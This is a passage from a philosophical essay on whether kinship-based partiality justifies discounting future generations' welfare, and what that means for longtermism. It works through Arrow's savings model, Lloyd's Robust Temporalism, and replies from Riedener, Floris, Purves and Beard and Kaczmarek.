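The argument might survive if the group's tie to a person were instead the *closest* tie that any member has, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on. This fits Mogensen's language, since he calls the next generation "our children" without counting how many parents each child has. The rule isn't absurd. Suppose three people can save only one of two drowning children. Two of them are one child's parents, and the third is the other child's only parent. It is far from obvious that they should save the child with two parents in the group.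 But Mogensen doesn't defend such a rule, and the modest explanation of the drowning case doesn't lead to it. In a stable population, a typical person has two children at 1/2 each and four grandchildren at 1/4 each. Everyone would then be indifferent between a benefit to each of their children and the same benefit to each of their grandchildren, so they would share no preference for the nearer generation.

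The remaining possibility is a social account of kinship, on which ties come from how people live together rather than from their genes. A tie based on raising and knowing someone could easily fade by more than half per generation, because parents usually do most of the raising. The sum of such ties would therefore decline, but it would do so abruptly. In the earlier illustration, people living 200 years from now had a weight of 1/85. Almost nobody alive today will meet them, so on this account their weight would already be close to the floor of 1/500, and δ would be almost zero from then on.

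Other social accounts of kinship support the opposite conclusion. Where people care most about continuing a family line, a distant heir may matter nearly as much as a near one, and adding up the ties would make later generations count for more. Mogensen wants to avoid taking sides on what makes someone kin, but once the argument moves from one family to a whole generation, whether there is any discount depends on that question.

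## Does the argument weaken the case for longtermism, and do its rivals do more?

Suppose that people alive today are together permitted to discount later generations' welfare on grounds of kinship, despite the problem of adding up their ties. They might hope that this would limit what they owe to the future. Economists often defend a positive δ because a δ of zero seems to require enormous sacrifices from whoever lives first. Parfit called this the Argument from Excessive Sacrifice.

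### Arrow's two-thirds

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, worked out how large the sacrifice might be. He used a simple economy in which a capital stock K produces αK of output each year, which people either consume or add to the stock. If δ is zero, the Ramsey formula becomes α = ηg, so consumption should grow at the rate α/η. Capital must grow at the same rate, which requires saving (α/η)K a year from an income of αK. People should therefore save 1/η of their income, however productive capital is. Arrow took η to be 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that δ must be positive, tentatively about 1% a year.

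He also took a more general argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose that only the first generation can make a certain investment, and that each unit of welfare it gives up brings a small benefit every year forever. With δ at zero, the benefits add up to infinity, so the first generation should always give up more. A constant positive δ prevents this. At 1.5%, one unit of welfare every year forever is worth about 67 units today, and no larger sacrifice is worth making for it. Kinship discounting doesn't keep the total finite, because a remote descendant's welfare still has a weight of at least 1/500 on Mogensen's figure, and an endless series of 1/500ths also adds up to infinity.

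Kinship discounting does reduce the saving required in Arrow's model, though Mogensen doesn't run the calculation. The earlier illustration set K (there, the weight on one of us relative to a stranger) at 500 and halved the top-up every 30 years. With those assumptions, a 5% return on capital and an η of 1.5, the best plan starts by saving about 36% of income, compared with 67% when δ is zero and 47% when it is a constant 1.5%. The floor of 1/500 hardly matters here, because people living centuries from now are so rich in this model that extra consumption does little for them.

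The floor matters much more when we can affect how many people live, or whether they live well. Large far-future populations could then dominate our decisions even at a weight of 1/500. Mogensen accepts this in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* and concludes that morality may require very great sacrifices of us after all. He adds that economists can avoid Arrow's conclusion in other ways, such as by assuming that extra consumption loses its value faster (a higher η). An η of 3 would cut Arrow's savings rate to one-third.

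Arrow ended his lecture with an agent-relative proposal. Each generation may give its own welfare more weight than that of later generations, but it should treat at least the very distant ones alike. No generation controls what the next one saves, so each must guess how its successors will behave. Arrow argued that the resulting path of saving would look as though somebody had chosen a constant discount rate. This might explain how a constant rate arises, but it doesn't give any generation a moral reason to apply one.

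### What we may do and what we must

Mogensen also distinguishes the discounting that morality permits from the discounting it requires. We may put our own welfare ahead of our descendants', but we don't have to. Nobody thinks a mother does wrong by caring more about her child's welfare than her own. But he thinks we must favour nearer descendants over more distant ones to some extent, though this duty is much weaker than the permission. A parent who gave no extra weight to their own child would be open to criticism.

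Suppose we must count a child at least 5 times as much as a remote descendant and may count the child up to 500 times as much. A generation could permissibly choose the factor of 5, and could also give up much of its own welfare for the far future. Kinship therefore gives people who want to make such sacrifices little reason not to. It mainly helps people who would rather not make them, and even the steepest discount it allows may not excuse them from doing so.

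Parfit answered the worry about sacrifice differently. He thought that perhaps no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, but that this wouldn't make later people's welfare less important. Such a limit would protect us however many descendants we have, which a floor of 1/500 can't do. It would also leave δ at zero when we choose between two later generations.

### A quadrillion descendants

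Mogensen doesn't apply his view to longtermism. Riedener does, and thinks it makes little difference even to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in what we ought to do. Under the stranger constraint, we should care about remote descendants at least as much as about unrelated people alive now, and we should care a great deal about those people. If we could affect the lives of a quadrillion strangers today, that would seem more pressing than almost anything else. To answer the objection that all living people are distant cousins, Riedener imagines that half of humanity descends from aliens exactly like us, and points out that we would still owe them considerable concern. Gratitude and friendship face the same difficulty, because they give us reason to care more about some people than about strangers, but never to care less about anyone.

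The numbers support him. Lloyd quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, that we should expect at least 10¹⁵ future people. This assumes a 1% chance that civilisation lasts the billion years for which they expect the Earth to stay habitable, with 10 billion people per century. At a weight of 1/500 each, 10¹⁵ people still count for as much as 2 × 10¹² people alive now, more than 200 times the present population. They would count for less than the present population only if each had a weight below about 1/125,000.

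By contrast, if we discount at a constant 1.5% a year and 10 billion people live in each century forever, everyone who will ever live counts for as much in total as about 6.7 billion people living today.

### When 1/500 would matter

A donor can change only a tiny part of the future, so its size doesn't settle what to do with the next dollar. Lloyd gives an example in which a discount of this size could matter. A donor has $3,500, which was enough to save one life through the Against Malaria Foundation on the estimate that Greaves and MacAskill used in 2019. Greaves and MacAskill also cited a range of $0.10 to $100 per year of life for reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. At the cheapest end, a 70-year life costs $7, so $3,500 adds 500 lives in expectation. If adding a life is as important as saving one, which Lloyd grants for the sake of argument, the donor should choose the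 malaria charity whenever a far-future life counts for less than 1/500 of a present one.

These costs are illustrative and not current, and the break-even weight depends heavily on them. The table applies Lloyd's method to the other costs that Greaves and MacAskill cited, including one for asteroid defence.

| Use of $3,500 | Cost per year of life | Expected future lives added | Break-even weight |
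|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology risk, lowest cost | $0.10 | 500 | 1/500 |
| Asteroid defence | $2.50 | 20 | 1/20 |
| Biotechnology risk, highest cost | $100 | 0.5 | None: malaria wins without a discount |

So a discount could change many particular choices even if it leaves the far future enormously important in total. At a weight of 1/500, the malaria charity would come out ahead of asteroid defence by a factor of 25. The same weight would make the options in Lloyd's example tie exactly, but this is a coincidence. Mogensen's 1/500 comes from a judgement about how much family loyalty is reasonable, while Lloyd's comes from the price of saving lives.

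However, most donors have no kinship reason to apply this discount. A donor in Toronto is typically unrelated to the children who would sleep under the malaria nets, so those children count as strangers. The future people count for at least as much, and for more if some of them are the donor's descendants, so the choice is still one life against 500. Kinship could favour the malaria charity only if the money belonged to the whole world community, to which those children are not strangers.

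### Counting for less than a stranger

To weaken longtermism for ordinary donors, a view would have to give remote descendants less weight than a stranger alive now. Lloyd defends one such view, Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In Lloyd's main case, a woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers, and she can stop only one missile. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a different town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. Many people whom Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000, although both groups are strangers to her.

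That choice requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year, and people may make it for other reasons. They may think somebody else could find a way to stop the missile within seventy years, even if the story rules this out. A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick gives mixed evidence. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 people a hundred years from now to match one that saves 100 people this year, which implies a δ of about 1.2%. But 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 people now. Lloyd replies that these respondents may simply have cared about equality between generations.

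Lloyd appeals to "regions of moral concern" to explain why time might matter. Your region is everything you could affect without influencing the past or exceeding the speed of light. The woman's region is almost the same as that of the people in the first town, five days from now. The people in the second town, seventy years from now, will be unable to affect the intervening decades. She therefore shares a moral burden with the first group that she doesn't share with the second, and Lloyd thinks this could create a special obligation, as friendship does.

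In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing a burden has this effect. They imagine George, who can rescue either his daughter or his ex-wife from a fire. His ex-wife shares his duties to their children, but he should obviously rescue his daughter. Lloyd avoids the wrong answer by looking at what people *could* influence rather than the duties they actually share. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that merely possible burdens seem even less important. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty to pay reparations, but it would be absurd for that possibility to strengthen what they owe one another.

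The size of the effect is a bigger problem. Lloyd agrees that the discount must level off, but suggests that it might do so below 1/500. More than 99.8% of our duty to save a stranger today would then come from our nearness in time rather than from the general duty to save anyone. Mogensen dismissed the bond between people who share a historical moment as far too weak to matter for policy, and it is hard to see how overlapping regions could create a bond hundreds of times stronger than our concern for a human being as such. Lloyd also accepts that individuals who aren't moral agents have no region of moral concern, so the argument gives us no reason to favour such individuals when they are nearer in time. Most people who die of malaria are young children, so unless their future agency counts, the argument doesn't cover most of the lives that the donor would save.

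Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, instead challenges the idea that distant future people already have equal moral status. On Floris's view, they are "expected persons", people who will probably exist, and they have rights against us now. But being an expected person matters only because being a person does, much as the opportunity to teach a child matters only because teaching the child does, so Floris infers that living people have a higher status at present. Unlike the view Caney attacks, this doesn't make anyone less important for being born late, since people born in 2500 will have full status once they exist.

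Living people's rights then take priority when the interests at stake are equally weighty. We should feed people who are starving now before preventing equally serious harm to people in the distant future, but we may not ignore severe climate damage to enjoy trivial benefits. Floris concludes that strong longtermism is false but that a moderate version survives, on which the long-term future is one key moral priority among others.

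The inference about status is doubtful. A cheque is valuable only because of the money it will bring, but a cheque that is certain to clear tomorrow needn't be worth less than the money. An opportunity is usually worth less than the thing itself because we might not take it, and discounting for risk already covers that. The view also offers little guidance on how numbers matter. Floris allows a weightier interest to override a living person's higher status, and longtermists will ask why a trillion equally weighty interests couldn't do so.

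### Longtermism in a human life

Riedener doesn't think any discount factor could express what is wrong with strong longtermism. Even if future people counted for a hundred-thousandth as much as we do, a longtermist could still win the argument by imagining a larger future population. He objects instead to what longtermism would do to the lives of people who followed it.

Riedener assumes that a good life consists partly of things like friendship, achievement and art, and that people in a million years will have versions of these that we can't imagine. Perhaps they will sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them, but we can't appreciate what would make such a performance good. We can only want future people to live well, whatever that involves, and Riedener thinks that acting on this abstract concern is inauthentic. He compares it to the work of a Zen teacher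 who has never felt the clarity of mind she recommends to her students.

He also thinks it would add little meaning to our lives. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, who has a very good life. Imani's life reflects Djamila's care and character, so it adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even if he could have predicted how well it would go. Our effects on people in a million years will depend on so many accidents that our position is closer to Egan's.

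Riedener concludes that we often have most reason to act for the sake of people living now or soon, however many far-future people we could help. He still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now. He considers the objection that even a one in ten thousand chance of future lives much like ours could mean an expected 100 billion such people. He replies that our way of life is very unlikely to stay the same for that long, and that the argument about meaning would apply even if it did.

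Riedener's view has trouble with public decisions, because authenticity and meaning belong to individual lives. His opening example is whether the United States should help Ukraine or spend the money on AI safety. An official who chose the less effective policy because it made their own work more meaningful would be misusing public money. Riedener's considerations are more convincing as limits on what morality can demand of a person choosing a career. Mogensen's argument, by contrast, is most useful when humanity acts as a whole.

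### Is partiality the only argument?

Lloyd also lists a defence from Avner de-Shalit, a communitarian philosopher who thinks we owe more to members of our own moral community, which can extend over several generations. This is another form of partiality, so the stranger constraint limits it too.

Duncan Purves defends discounting without relying on partiality. If a policy changes who is born, people who live later are more likely to owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, they have some reason to be glad of the policy, so Purves thinks we may discount the costs it imposes on them. But this argument applies only to costs to later people whose lives are worth living, so it gives us no reason to care less about whether there are any later people.

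Beard and Kaczmarek base their own argument on the fact that we can help later people but they can't help us. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, joined by a one-way tunnel from shaft A to shaft B. Rescuers in either shaft can reach the miners in B, but only rescuers in A can help the miners in A. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care in total. They conclude that the rescuers in A should care more about the miners beside them, and that for similar reasons we should care more about people alive now.

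Beard and Kaczmarek don't think this weakens the case for preventing human extinction much. A positive δ greatly reduces our reasons to make a good future slightly better, but it has much less effect on our reasons to make sure there is a future. Their own principle supports this view, since people in 2500 can't prevent an extinction that happens in 2050. They leave open what we should do if we know that later people could help one another but won't.

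Partiality is therefore not the only ethical basis for a positive δ, but the argument from it starts with a belief that nearly everyone already holds, that parents may favour their own children. The arguments of Lloyd and Floris could justify caring less about remote descendants than about living strangers, but their premises about shared time and unequal status are much easier to reject.
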